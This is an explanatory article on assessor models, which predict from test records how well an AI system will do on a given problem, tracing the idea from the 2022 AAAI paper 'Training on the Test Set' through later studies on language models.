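# "Training on the Test Set" (2022) and assessor models that predict where AI systems succeed

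## What the paper proposed and what it found wrong with AI testing

An assessor is a machine learning model that predicts how well another AI system will do on a particular problem, before anyone runs the system on it. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed introduced the concept in *Training on the Test Set* (2022) as a remedy for a weakness they saw in the way researchers test AI. The six-page paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. They presented it in February at the 2022 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in the Blue Sky track for forward-looking ideas, and the proceedings followed in June. All three have worked at the Valencian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Spain.

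"Training on the Test Set" argued that many of AI's present and future problems come from poor assessment of how systems behave, not from the systems' limitations. Tests produce averages, which "lack detail and quantified uncertainty" about how a particular system will behave on a new problem, which is what a user most needs to know. A single problem, such as an exam question or a car journey, is called an instance. In the paper's notation, π is the system's profile, a description of it by features such as its identity, size, architecture or settings, and μ is the particular situation of the problem.

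Better assessment can change where people use an AI system, but it cannot fix the system's limitations. If a car cannot drive in fog, for example, better assessment can only change whether anyone sends it out in fog.

### What an average leaves out

Most AI testing relies on benchmarks. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets paired with a metric. The data typically include a test set and sometimes training data. GSM8K, an older collection of school arithmetic problems, is a simple example. According to Discover Magazine's *How Leaky Datasets Undermine AI Math Reasoning Claims*, it has about 7,500 training questions and 1,000 test questions. One question asks how many pages a man writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. The answer is 624. A developer trains a model on the training questions, runs it on the test questions,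 marks each answer right or wrong, and reports the share it got right.

Suppose that share is 90%. The developer had 1,000 results but kept only that number. The 100 wrong answers might all involve fractions, all come from long questions, or follow no pattern, and the score would still be 90%. Someone with a new question about fractions learns only from the score that the system is good at arithmetic in general.

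The number also depends on the mix of questions. Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022), in *Not a Number*, imagined an agent that has to find its way to a reward and succeeds in half of 100 trials. If it then passes 1,000 more trials in which the reward is directly in front of it, its overall success rate rises to about 95%, even though it navigates no better than before.

The same paper used self-driving cars to show how much information an average leaves out. Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, a journal paper with Hernández-Orallo as its senior author, adapted the illustration to six imaginary cars, A to F, each of which completes 62.5% of its journeys safely. Each car's performance can be drawn as a grid, with road windingness along one side, fog thickness along the other, and each square coloured by how well the car copes in those conditions.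 Car A's failures depend on the bends, so a simple curve based on windingness alone predicts them well. Car B's failures depend on the fog. A forecaster needs both features to predict the failures of C and D. The failures of E and F fit no simple function of fog and bends.

A passenger can use the map to decide whether to get into car A, but for car F the passenger knows only that it succeeds 62.5% of the time, whatever the weather. A ranking by success rate would place the two cars equal.

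"Unpredictable" here means that a simple formula can't predict the results from fog and bends. Car E's failures might still depend on something nobody recorded, such as low sun. Burnell's team found a similar case among real systems in the results of the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition first held in 2019 in which AI agents attempt tasks inspired by animal cognition in a simulated arena. Two entrants, Sparklemotion and Juohmaru, had similar success rates on 99 simple tasks of fetching a reward. Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close. Size and distance didn't usefully predict Sparklemotion's results, which depended partly on a feature the researchers had classed as irrelevant, the side the reward was on. Sparklemotion was fairly good at reaching rewards on its left and poor at reaching those on its right.

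### Which model trains on the test set

In ordinary machine learning, training on the test set is an error or a fraud. A model that has already seen the questions and answers can reproduce them from memory, so its score is no longer evidence of how it would do on new ones. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) list it as a wrongful practice, along with leakage and data contamination. They distinguish it from "training on the test task", where developers add task-relevant material, but not the test items themselves, during a language model's early training. They don't consider this malpractice, but they found that it also confounds evaluation.

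Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave the phrase a different meaning, because the model they train on the test results is a second one, called the assessor. The system under test takes the test as usual and learns nothing from it. Each result becomes an evaluation record, ⟨π, μ, r⟩, which holds the system's profile π, the instance μ and the score r. The assessor trains on these records. They wrote it as R̂(r | π, μ) and described it as a conditional probability estimator, which takes a system and an instance and returns a probability for each possible score. If an answer can only be right or wrong, the assessor's output is simply the probability that it is right.

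Zhou and colleagues distinguish the "base" problem, which is the system's own task, such as driving to the destination, from the "alt" problem, which is predicting whether the system will succeed. An assessor for a car has to predict which journeys will end safely, but it doesn't have to know how to drive or which lane the car will choose.

Assessors, like other AI systems, need to be tested on data they weren't trained on. An assessor trained and tested on the same thousand records can score very well by memorizing them. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for assessors, randomly divides the questions of an existing test called MMLU-Pro into three fixed parts. Assessors train on the first part, their developers use the second to choose among them, and the third determines the final score.

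Leakage can also occur, less obviously, when an assessor is trained on the pooled results of several systems. An assessor that has seen system X fail a question may predict system Y's result on that question well merely because it has learned that the question is hard. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) prevents this by splitting the records by instance, so that no question in the assessor's test set appears in its training data, whichever system answered it. This matches the use that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had in mind, which was predicting how systems would do on new problems.

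### The system-problem space

The paper's subtitle is *Mapping the System-Problem Space in AI*. This space consists of every pairing of a system with an instance, and each pairing has its own distribution of scores. The invented table below shows systems as rows and instances as columns, with 1 for a safe arrival, 0 for a failure and a question mark for a journey nobody has tested.

| | Straight road, clear | Winding road, clear | Straight road, fog | Winding road, fog |
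|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| Car B | 1 | 1 | ? | 0 |
| Car B, next version | 1 | ? | 0 | ? |

A conventional test report averages each car's row of results and ignores the gaps, whereas an assessor predicts the missing results. Car A failed on a winding road in clear weather and coped with fog on a straight one, so the best guess is that it would fail on a winding road in fog. Car B handled a winding road in clear weather but failed on one in fog, which suggests that fog is the problem. Car B's next version failed on a straight road in fog, which is further evidence. The missing result for car B, on a straight road in fog, is therefore probably a 0, meaning failure. This prediction relies partly on results from a different car, which an average of car B's own row doesn't include.

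In practice, each cell holds a probability distribution over results rather than a single digit, because the same car on the same road may arrive on Monday and fail on Tuesday. An evaluation record is one draw from that distribution. *Beyond the high score* (2025) therefore describes assessors as models that aim at a general mapping between the space of systems, the space of instances and the distribution of scores.

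A gap can also be a whole column, if no car has tried a journey, or a whole row, if nobody has tested a car. The assessor can't fill these gaps using names, because a new name carries no information, but it can use descriptions. If the record describes a new journey as "winding, light fog", the assessor can compare it with journeys already in the record. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) formalises this by treating a task as a set of instances μ that vary along parameters x₁ to xₙ, so that fixing the parameters fixes the instance. The parameters have to include the ones that affect performance. If only size and distance had been recorded, Sparklemotion's trouble with its right-hand side would have gone unnoticed.

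An assessor is trained on the table of individual results, so anyone who publishes an average and discards those results also discards the assessor's training data. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science*, criticized both the use of aggregate metrics and the lack of access to results. Its fifteen authors included all three people who wrote the 2022 paper.

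### How to tell a good prediction from a bad one

An assessor produces probabilities, and the outcome of one journey cannot show whether "70% likely to succeed" was right. Researchers therefore judge assessors over many predictions, mostly with three measures.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A lower score is better. If an assessor gives four journeys chances of success of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and only the first and third succeed, the squared errors are 0.01, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.04, and their mean is about 0.19. Predicting 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25.

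Even a perfect forecaster may not reach a Brier score of zero, because more data can't remove the error due to chance. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best forecast is 0.7 on every toss, and its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The two successes and two failures among the journeys above make four pairs. The assessor ranked three of them correctly, but in the fourth it gave 0.4 to the success and 0.6 to the failure, so its AUROC is 0.75.

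The two measures can disagree badly. If a system fails 95% of the time, an assessor that always predicts a 5% chance of success gets a Brier score of about 0.05, which looks very good, but an AUROC of only 0.5, because it gives every instance the same prediction. For this reason, Pacchiardi and colleagues warn against comparing raw Brier scores across language models with different success rates.

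Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If an assessor gives 100 journeys an 80% chance of success and 80 succeed, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 65 succeed, the gap is 0.15. Suppose it gives another 100 journeys a 30% chance and 35 succeed, a gap of 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each group, so here it is 0.10.

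Good calibration is easy to achieve on its own. An assessor that answered "62.5%" for every journey by any of the six cars would be perfectly calibrated over all their journeys, but its AUROC would be 0.5. An average score used to make predictions is in effect an assessor like this, because it gives the same answer to every question.

All three measures rate the predictions, not the system, and even a useless system that always fails is perfectly predictable. Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two systems on one dataset. System A gets 66% of the answers right, and its assessor has a Brier score of 0.132. System B gets only 50% right, but its assessor has a better score of 0.029, so a user could almost always tell which answers to trust.

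Brier scores show how much predictive accuracy averages lose, at least in one case. Zhou and colleagues report the scores for five ways of predicting success on the Animal-AI results that Burnell's team had analysed. Always predicting the more common outcome scored 0.453. Using the overall success rate of all agents as the forecast for every attempt scored 0.248, and using each agent's own success rate scored 0.176. A decision-tree model given the agent's identity and all the recorded features of the task scored 0.148. With just three features (the reward's size, its distance, and whether it was in front of the agent or behind), it scored 0.154.

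Predictions based on an agent's own success rate had an error of 0.176, and knowing the task as well cut that to 0.148, or by about a sixth. This comparison bears on the 2022 diagnosis because a leaderboard would publish the agent's own success rate. Most of the improvement over using the overall average had already come from knowing which agent was playing. The tasks were simple and described by a handful of features, and some of the remaining error may be chance, as with the coin, so the reduction of a sixth is a poor guide to what a richer description of the problem could add.

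## How an assessor is built and what it can be used for

The decision tree that predicted the Animal-AI results was already an assessor, because it took an agent and a task and returned a chance of success. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues write an assessor as R̂(r | π, μ). R is the true distribution of scores r, which nobody can observe directly, and the hat marks an estimate of it. The vertical bar means "given" the profile π and the instance μ. If R̂(r = 1 | car B, straight road in fog) is 0.2, the assessor estimates that car B has a 20% chance of arriving safely on that journey.

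For a pass-or-fail score, the assessor returns one probability. If an examiner marks essays from 0 to 5, it returns six probabilities, one for each mark, and a user can multiply each mark by its probability and add up the results to get the expected mark. For a score on a continuous scale, such as an error in kilowatt-hours, the assessor returns a probability density.

### Building one

In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) built an assessor for language models that do data wrangling, which means putting messy spreadsheet entries, such as "Jul 2nd, 2019 13:37:37 (EDT)", into a standard format. The language model's prompt contains up to ten solved examples, known as shots, followed by the entry to convert.

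To build an assessor, "Training on the Test Set" first pooled about 232,000 evaluation results on 119 tasks, 146,000 of them from four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and 86,000 from 22 Google models. This was possible only because two earlier projects had kept the result for every question.

Next they chose features. The system's profile consisted of its identity, architecture and number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a neural network). The instance features were the number of shots and 54 yes-or-no properties of each piece of text in the prompt, such as whether it contains digits or starts with one. A prompt with two solved examples has five pieces of text (two inputs, two outputs and the new entry), so it has 270 such features. The score was 1 if the model's output matched the target exactly and 0 otherwise.

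The only firm requirement for a feature is that it be available without running the system. This rules out the length of a model's answer, which might predict errors well but is known only after the model has answered.

The third step is to split the records into a training set and a test set. Each question produces many records, because 26 models attempt it with different numbers of shots. If the records were split at random, the assessor could recognise a test question by its features, having seen another model's attempt at it in training. The test would then overstate how well the assessor will do in use, where new questions have no earlier records.

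Zhou and colleagues used 194,000 records for training and 38,000 for testing, and kept all the records of each question in the same set. This ensured that the assessor wasn't tested on questions it had seen in training. But every system in the test set also appeared in the training set, so a good result there doesn't show that the assessor would work for a new system. To test that, a developer has to hold out all the records of some systems. Similarly, testing the assessor on a new kind of task requires holding out whole tasks.

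The fourth step is to fit a model, using any method that produces probabilities. "Training on the Test Set" uses a random forest, which combines the outputs of 100 decision trees. The paper estimates that one prediction takes about 1,450 comparisons, whereas running the largest GPT-3 model involves computing with 175 billion parameters.

The last step is to check the predictions on the test records. If they are poorly calibrated, a developer can use separate data to fit a correction from predicted to observed frequencies. Poor calibration was much of the reason Zhou and colleagues' assessor did worse than GPT-3's own confidence estimates, so they suggested isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls.

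### What sets assessors apart

An assessor makes its prediction in advance, so it needs neither the system's output nor the ability to run the system. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* presents this independence as an advantage for accountability, because an outside auditor can build the assessor, including for data that the system's developer never used. The auditor still needs test results, which someone has to get by running the system.

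Assessors also model a system's observed behaviour rather than its inner workings. *Predictable artificial intelligence* points out that the same approach therefore suits a planning algorithm as well as a neural network, and can predict safety, fairness, energy use or response time as easily as correctness. However, an assessor can learn to predict only what testers recorded, so it cannot learn to predict toxicity if no tester marked answers for it.

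A specific assessor learns from one system's records and needs only the instance as input. A generic assessor also takes the system's profile as input, so it can learn from many systems at once. It can learn, for instance, that a weaker system will probably fail on questions similar to those that several stronger systems failed. A generic assessor can also make predictions for a system that doesn't exist yet, using planned properties such as its size, but this is extrapolation, and its accuracy depends on the new system resembling the old ones.

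### Using the predictions

Predictions for single instances can be averaged, compared or checked against a threshold. Take two invented systems and two types of question, x and y, with these predicted chances of success:

| | Type x | Type y | Average on an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| System B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A leaderboard built on an equal mix would show a tie. But if 80% of its customers' questions are type x, a company should expect A to score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.78, while B would still score 0.60. The company can work this out from an estimate of its own mix of questions, without running a new test.

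It could also use both systems. Sending each x to A and each y to B, which is called routing, gives an expected score of 0.75 on the equal mix, better than either system alone. Zhou and colleagues describe a data science team that also considers price, sending each job to the cheapest language model likely to get it right. They suggest the same reasoning for models that improve with more thinking time, so that a model isn't given a hundred seconds when five will probably be enough.

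Sometimes the best choice is not to run a system at all. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and A is the only system available. A's expected score on type y is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the company should withhold those questions from A. On the equal mix, answering only x would average 0.4 per question, counting withheld questions as 0, compared with 0.2 for answering everything.

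This is a reject rule. If a right answer earns g and a wrong one costs c, running the system makes money on average when its chance of success is above c / (g + c). With equal stakes the threshold is 0.5. If a mistake costs nine times what a right answer earns, the threshold rises to 0.9, so B should answer nothing and A only breaks even on x. A higher threshold makes the accepted answers more reliable but rejects more questions that the system would have got right. The rule also depends on calibration. If A's real success rate on x were 0.8, the company would lose money at these stakes while believing it was breaking even.

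### Self-estimates, verifiers and meta-learning

The classic reject rule relies on self-estimation. A language model assigns a probability to the text it writes, and a user can treat that probability as the model's confidence and discard answers below a threshold. The model has to generate an answer first, whereas an assessor can reject the question before the model uses any compute on it.

Zhou and colleagues list further weaknesses of self-estimates. A system can draw only on its own training data, not on other systems' failures, and training on human preferences has significantly worsened the calibration of language models. Training a system to estimate its own success may also worsen its performance on the task. Still, a self-estimate has the clear advantage that it can reflect how the system processed the question. On the data-wrangling tasks, GPT-3's self-estimates were slightly more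 accurate than the assessor's estimates.

A verifier, such as a content filter, judges an output after the system has produced it. Judging is easier when the output is available, especially for safety, so a verifier should often be more accurate than an assessor. But it helps little when the output is an action that nobody can undo, such as a car journey that ends in a crash. A developer can use both, with an assessor to screen requests and a verifier to check answers.

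Meta-learning is closer to assessors in method because it also learns from the past results of many systems. It usually chooses an algorithm or its settings for a whole new dataset, based on average performance. In the example above, it might choose between A and B for the company's entire workload, but it would not send x to one and y to the other.

### Item response theory

The nearest relative of the assessor comes from psychometrics, the science of mental measurement. Item response theory (IRT) treats each question as an item with its own difficulty and each test-taker as having an ability, and it estimates both from a table of right and wrong answers. In the form that Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *When AI Difficulty is Easy*, applied to AI, the chance that system j gets item i right is

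P(Uⱼᵢ = 1 | θⱼ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)))

Here Uⱼᵢ is the result, θⱼ is the system's ability and bᵢ is the item's difficulty. The discrimination aᵢ sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. For an item with difficulty 3 and discrimination 2, a system of ability 2 has a 12% chance of success, one of ability 3 has a 50% chance and one of ability 4 has an 88% chance.

Like R̂(r | π, μ), the formula predicts how a system will do on an instance, but it describes the system with one number and the instance with two. As long as discrimination is positive, the system with more ability has the better chance on every instance, so the formula cannot reproduce systems A and B, where A is better on x and B is better on y. Extensions of IRT that give each system several abilities can reproduce this pattern.

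New questions are harder for IRT to handle, because it estimates an item's difficulty from the results of systems that have attempted it. An item that no system has attempted therefore has no difficulty value. *Item Response Theory for NLP*, the slides for a 2024 tutorial, calls this issue critical in AI because it rules out predicting performance on new instances. A second objection in the slides is that a system's estimated ability depends on which other systems are in the table of results.

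*When AI Difficulty is Easy* presents a way to predict the difficulty of new questions. It appeared at the same AAAI conference as the assessor paper and shares two of its authors. Martínez-Plumed's team took 18 benchmarks, each with results from at least ten systems, and calculated the IRT difficulty of every instance. They then trained a second model to predict that difficulty from the instance's features, so the method needs no previous results for a new instance.

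"Training on the Test Set" measured success partly by Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when their order is identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. On the 12 benchmarks described by tables of features, which ranged from diabetes diagnosis to theorem proving, random forests achieved correlations between 0.65 and 0.90. On three of the four image benchmarks, the correlation was at least 0.83. The team judged the results more than satisfactory on 15 of the 18 benchmarks.

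The method failed on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and on IMDb and SST-2, where systems judge whether a text is positive or negative. The best correlations were 0.12, 0.18 and 0.01 respectively. A shortage of data may explain the two text results, since those benchmarks had only 872 instances each and a dozen systems or fewer. CIFAR-10 had plenty of data, with 60,000 images and 156 systems, and the team found no easy explanation for the failure there.

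IRT difficulty was also easier to predict than the simplest alternative, the share of systems that fail an instance. Across the 12 feature-based benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.79 for the simplest form of IRT, which fixes discrimination at 1, and 0.65 for the failure share. Results on a letter-recognition benchmark also support the distinction between doing a task and predicting success at it, because the feature that best predicted a letter's difficulty was different from the one most useful for identifying the letter.

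A difficulty estimate describes only the instance, so it can't be used to choose between two systems. However, it can help to interpret a failure. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggest that if a strong system suddenly fails on a batch of easy instances, the data may have changed or somebody may be attacking the system.

### Which score to train on

When scores are graded, the builder of an assessor also has to decide which score it should predict. Suppose a model forecasts how much energy each household will use, and its owner cares about the squared error of each forecast. The builder could train the assessor directly on squared errors, or train it on absolute errors and then square its predictions. In *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo tested whether training on a substitute score in this way works better.

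They used ten datasets for predicting a quantity and ten for choosing between two classes. On each dataset they trained 255 configurations of five tree-based methods, recorded the results on test data, and split those results by instance to train and test the assessors. They again used Spearman correlation to compare how well the assessors ranked the errors. The substitute's net score was the number of datasets on which it did significantly better minus the number on which it did significantly worse, so it could range from −10 to +10.

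Signed errors were poor substitutes, even though they contain more information than unsigned errors. They show whether a forecast was too high or too low, as well as by how much. When the target was squared error, training on its signed version scored −9 with XGBoost, a widely used tree-based method, as the assessor. The problem is that errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If half of a group of similar households use 10 units more than forecast and half use 10 units less, the average signed error is 0, so an assessor that learns this average will predict no error even though every squared error is 100.

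Logistic error was the substitute that worked. It grows with the size of the mistake but levels off towards 1. An average-sized error counts as 0.5, one twice that size as 0.8, and one ten times that size as almost exactly 1. With squared error, a mistake ten times the average size counts a hundred times as much as an average one, so a few very large errors can dominate what the assessor learns. With XGBoost, training on logistic error scored +8 when the target was squared error and +3 when it was absolute error.

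In the two-class problems, the scores depended on the probability that the system gave to the correct class. Training the assessor on the logarithm of that probability, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, usually worked better than training it directly on the target score. It did better on 8 of 10 datasets when the target was the quadratic score, a relative of the Brier score, and on 9 of 10 when the target was the spherical score, another standard way to grade probabilities.

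The gains from logistic error were smaller than the number of wins suggests, and the experiments covered only tree-based models on tabular data. Spearman correlation measures only whether the assessor ranked the errors correctly, but a company that acts on a forecast only if the predicted error is below a fixed limit also needs the predicted sizes to be accurate. For answers that are either right or wrong, converting the score makes no real difference, because its logarithm or square still has only two values.

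## How well assessors have predicted language models

Prediction gets harder as cases differ more from an assessor's records. Assessors have done well on new questions from familiar tasks, and nearly as well on familiar questions given to systems they had no records of. Their results on new tasks have been worse and less consistent.

### New questions from familiar tasks

The first test on language models was the data-wrangling experiment in *Reject Before You Run*, in which Zhou and colleagues used a random forest to predict how GPT-3 and Google's BIG-G models would do on new questions. Those models are now history, but the experiment is still useful because it compared an assessor directly with a system's own confidence. On the GPT-3 results, the comparison came out as follows:

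| | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration loss | Refinement loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | 0.916 | 0.135 | 0.024 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3's self-estimates | 0.929 | 0.110 | 0.005 | 0.105 |

The Brier score is the sum of the last two columns. The assessor was almost as good as GPT-3 on refinement loss, which measures how poorly the predictions separate successes from failures. Calibration loss accounted for about three quarters of the gap between their Brier scores.

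The self-estimates improved more with model size than the assessor's predictions did. For the smallest GPT-3 model, the assessor's AUROC was 0.901 and the self-estimates' was 0.908. For the largest, the figures were 0.917 and 0.944. The BIG-G logs contained no self-estimates. The assessor's AUROC for individual BIG-G models ranged from 0.636 to 0.919.

The prompts also contained some easy clues, such as the number of solved examples. The largest GPT-3 model got 56% of answers right with one example and almost 90% with ten, and an assessor can in effect count them. Information about the system mattered less than the prompt. Without the system's identity or size, the AUROC over all the models was about 0.87, and adding the number of parameters raised it to about 0.92.

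Zhou and colleagues then tried a reject rule on the GPT-3 test results, withholding every question to which the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success. These are the counts in their table, which add up to slightly more than the total of 24,604 in their text:

| | GPT-3 failed | GPT-3 succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 5,114 | 226 | 5,340 |
| Accepted | 6,004 | 13,481 | 19,485 |

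The rule removed 46% of the failures (5,114 of 11,118) and under 2% of the successes (226 of 13,707). Accuracy rose from 55.2% on the full set to 69.2% on the remaining questions, and GPT-3 had about a fifth fewer questions to answer.

However, the assessor was overconfident about the questions it rejected. If its probabilities had been right, the language model would have answered at most 53 of those 5,340 questions correctly. It answered 226 correctly, or 4.2%.

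That error could be expensive. A 1% threshold makes sense if a right answer is worth 100 times the cost of running the model and a wrong answer does no other harm. If each run costs one unit, rejecting 5,340 questions saves 5,340 units but gives up 226 right answers worth 22,600 units. The threshold would have saved money only if each run cost more than about 4.2% of the value of a right answer.

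### New systems

A company that switches to a new language model has no records of the model's results to train an assessor on. The 2022 assessor could have used the new model's size, but developers of proprietary models often don't publish it. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) instead described each model by which of about 100 reference questions it answered correctly.

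Their generic assessor combines this profile with a description of the new question, often its similarity to each reference question. They measured similarity using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. If the new question resembles reference questions that the model failed, the assessor can predict another failure. This method requires correct answers to the reference questions, but not to the new one.

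The test was deliberately hard because the assessor had to predict the success of models it had not learned from. On a collection of 37,529 reasoning questions, it learned from OpenAI's older models and then predicted how four versions of GPT-4 would do. On a second collection, HELM-Lite, it learned from other companies' models and then made predictions for models from Anthropic and Meta.

When the new questions came from the same mix as the training questions, the generic assessor did only slightly worse than specific assessors. Each specific assessor needed the new model's results on all the training and validation questions, which numbered more than 26,000 in the reasoning collection. Using more than about 100 reference questions helped little, and picking them at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods.

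Pacchiardi and colleagues also withheld some types of question from training, such as arithmetic or causal reasoning. Predictions generally became much worse, and no method was consistently best. On some of these tests, the generic assessor was less accurate than a simpler one that had no information about which model was answering. Specific assessors also did poorly on some tests, although they were trained on thousands of the new model's results on other types of question. A hundred questions were therefore enough to characterise a new model only when the assessor had been trained on the type of question it was predicting.

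The team suggested two explanations. Embeddings may fail to capture what makes a question hard, or language models may be inherently difficult to predict on unfamiliar material. A better description of the questions would solve the first problem but not the second.

Predicting a new system's average score takes even fewer questions. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected the results of 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They fitted a form of item response theory that gives each model several abilities. They then chose questions for a new model one at a time, picking the one expected to reduce the uncertainty of the predictions most. After 16 questions, they could predict the model's average on 112 tasks it hadn't attempted with a mean error of less than seven percentage points.

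Those tasks were new only to the model under test, because other models had already answered the questions in them. The main analysis also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The newest evidence, which includes systems released in 2026, comes from *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026). Language models estimated a named system's accuracy on a benchmark before seeing any of its graded answers there. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each ranked 77% to 80% of pairs of systems correctly, compared with 64% for assuming that the newer system is better. For Opus, the system's name alone was almost as useful as a full description that included its developer and release date.

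A language model used in this way is a generic assessor that relies on what its training data contained about other systems. Its advantage shrinks on newer material. On eight benchmarks released after Opus's training cutoff in June 2026, Opus ordered only two percentage points more pairs correctly than sorting by release date did, which could be chance. For 44 systems released after the cutoff, its lead was eight points. But published scores on other benchmarks, which Opus did not see, predicted those systems' results best, ordering 83% of pairs correctly.

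Opus was also much better at comparing systems than at comparing questions. On four of five large benchmarks, its estimates explained 69% to 91% of the differences between systems, but its difficulty ratings explained only 7% to 42% of the differences between questions.

Shan and colleagues used the estimates in trial runs of a competition at the 2026 NeurIPS conference, where entrants predict a system's individual answers on hidden benchmarks. Before the first graded answer, the estimates had a Brier score of 0.199, compared with 0.250 for predicting 50% every time. Every question in a benchmark received the same prediction at that stage, so the gain came entirely from better guesses at each system's average. In simulations, the gain had almost disappeared after about seven graded answers.

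### New tasks

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tested whether describing questions better would help assessors with unfamiliar tasks. They wrote 18 rubrics, each rating one demand of a question from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves, which matters because ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one.

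In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look may require level 4 in understanding other minds but level 0 in quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The team added a nineteenth feature, unguessability, which is lower for multiple-choice questions than for open-ended ones. For each of 15 language models, they trained a random forest to predict success from the 19 features.

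They compared it with two assessors that used the text itself. One was a random forest given the average of the question's word embeddings, and the other was a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to predict success. The AUROCs below are averages over the 15 systems that give more weight to the more accurate ones:

| Assessor's input | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
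|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Full text, fine-tuned model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the demand-based assessor only matched the fine-tuned model, although it trained in four seconds per system instead of 300 hours on a graphics processor. Its advantage appeared when the team withheld whole tasks from training and grew when the team withheld whole benchmarks. On those benchmarks, the embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. The demand-based assessor was also the best calibrated in all three tests. Its expected calibration error was 0.011 on familiar tasks and 0.037 on unseen benchmarks, compared with 0.043 and 0.121 for the fine-tuned model.

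These figures are from the 2025 preprint. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published the study in *Nature* under the same title. The supplement to the *Nature* version gives an AUROC of 0.881 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, compared with 0.882 in the preprint.

According to the preprint, the difference arises because the demand-based assessor is less prone to overfit to spurious features. Embeddings mostly reflect a text's topic and wording, which can be enough for an assessor to recognise a familiar task and use what it has learned about how often the system succeeds at it. Topic and wording are much less useful on a task with no records. A demand level is meant to have the same meaning on every task. If a system usually fails law-school admission questions that need level 4 logical reasoning, it will probably fail a level 4 logic puzzle too, even if the two texts have no words in common.

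This result favours the first of the two explanations for the poor predictions in *100 instances is all you need*. Much of the apparent unpredictability came from how researchers had described the questions.

The same scales can describe a system's abilities. If a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because the second demand exceeds the system's ability on that scale. In the *Nature* supplement, Zhou and colleagues used this idea in a formula that needs no trained assessor. For each scale, the formula converts the gap between ability a and demand d into a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d))), and then takes a kind of average of the 18 probabilities and a term for guessing. The best version had an AUROC of 0.757 but was poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.106.

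In the supplement, an assessor that used only unusualness, amount of work and unguessability had an AUROC of 0.742 on familiar tasks and 0.701 on unseen ones. A good part of existing benchmarks' predictability therefore has little to do with the abilities they are supposed to measure. A single assessor trained on the results of all 15 systems did about as well as separate assessors, with an AUROC of 0.838 on familiar tasks and 0.812 on unseen ones. Each system already had about 16,000 results of its own, so the other systems' records added little.

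Predictions for reasoning models transferred worst. The demand-based assessor's AUROC for GPT-4o fell from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on unseen benchmarks, while its AUROC for o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, fell from 0.853 to 0.710. Zhou and colleagues blame gaps in their data, including too few questions hard enough to make the best models fail. Stronger models would make that shortage worse unless researchers add harder questions and extend the scales, as the team proposes to do.

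The method also takes more compute than the 2022 assessor, because a language model has to rate each question before the random forest can make a prediction.

### Self-estimates and activation probes

In 2022, GPT-3 narrowly beat the assessor at predicting its own success. According to the *Nature* supplement, Schellaert and colleagues later built assessors for more than 100 BIG-bench tasks, and these predicted success better than the models' own confidence did.

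In *RPRA* (2026), models made forecasts before answering, and the accuracy of those forecasts varied widely between datasets. Reasoning models were often better at forecasting, while smaller models typically did no better than random guessing.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used a language model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model reads a question, to predict whether its answer would be right. They recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had generated anything, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to make the prediction. A probe learns from one system's past results, as a specific assessor does, but unlike an assessor it needs access to the system's internals and requires the system to read the question.

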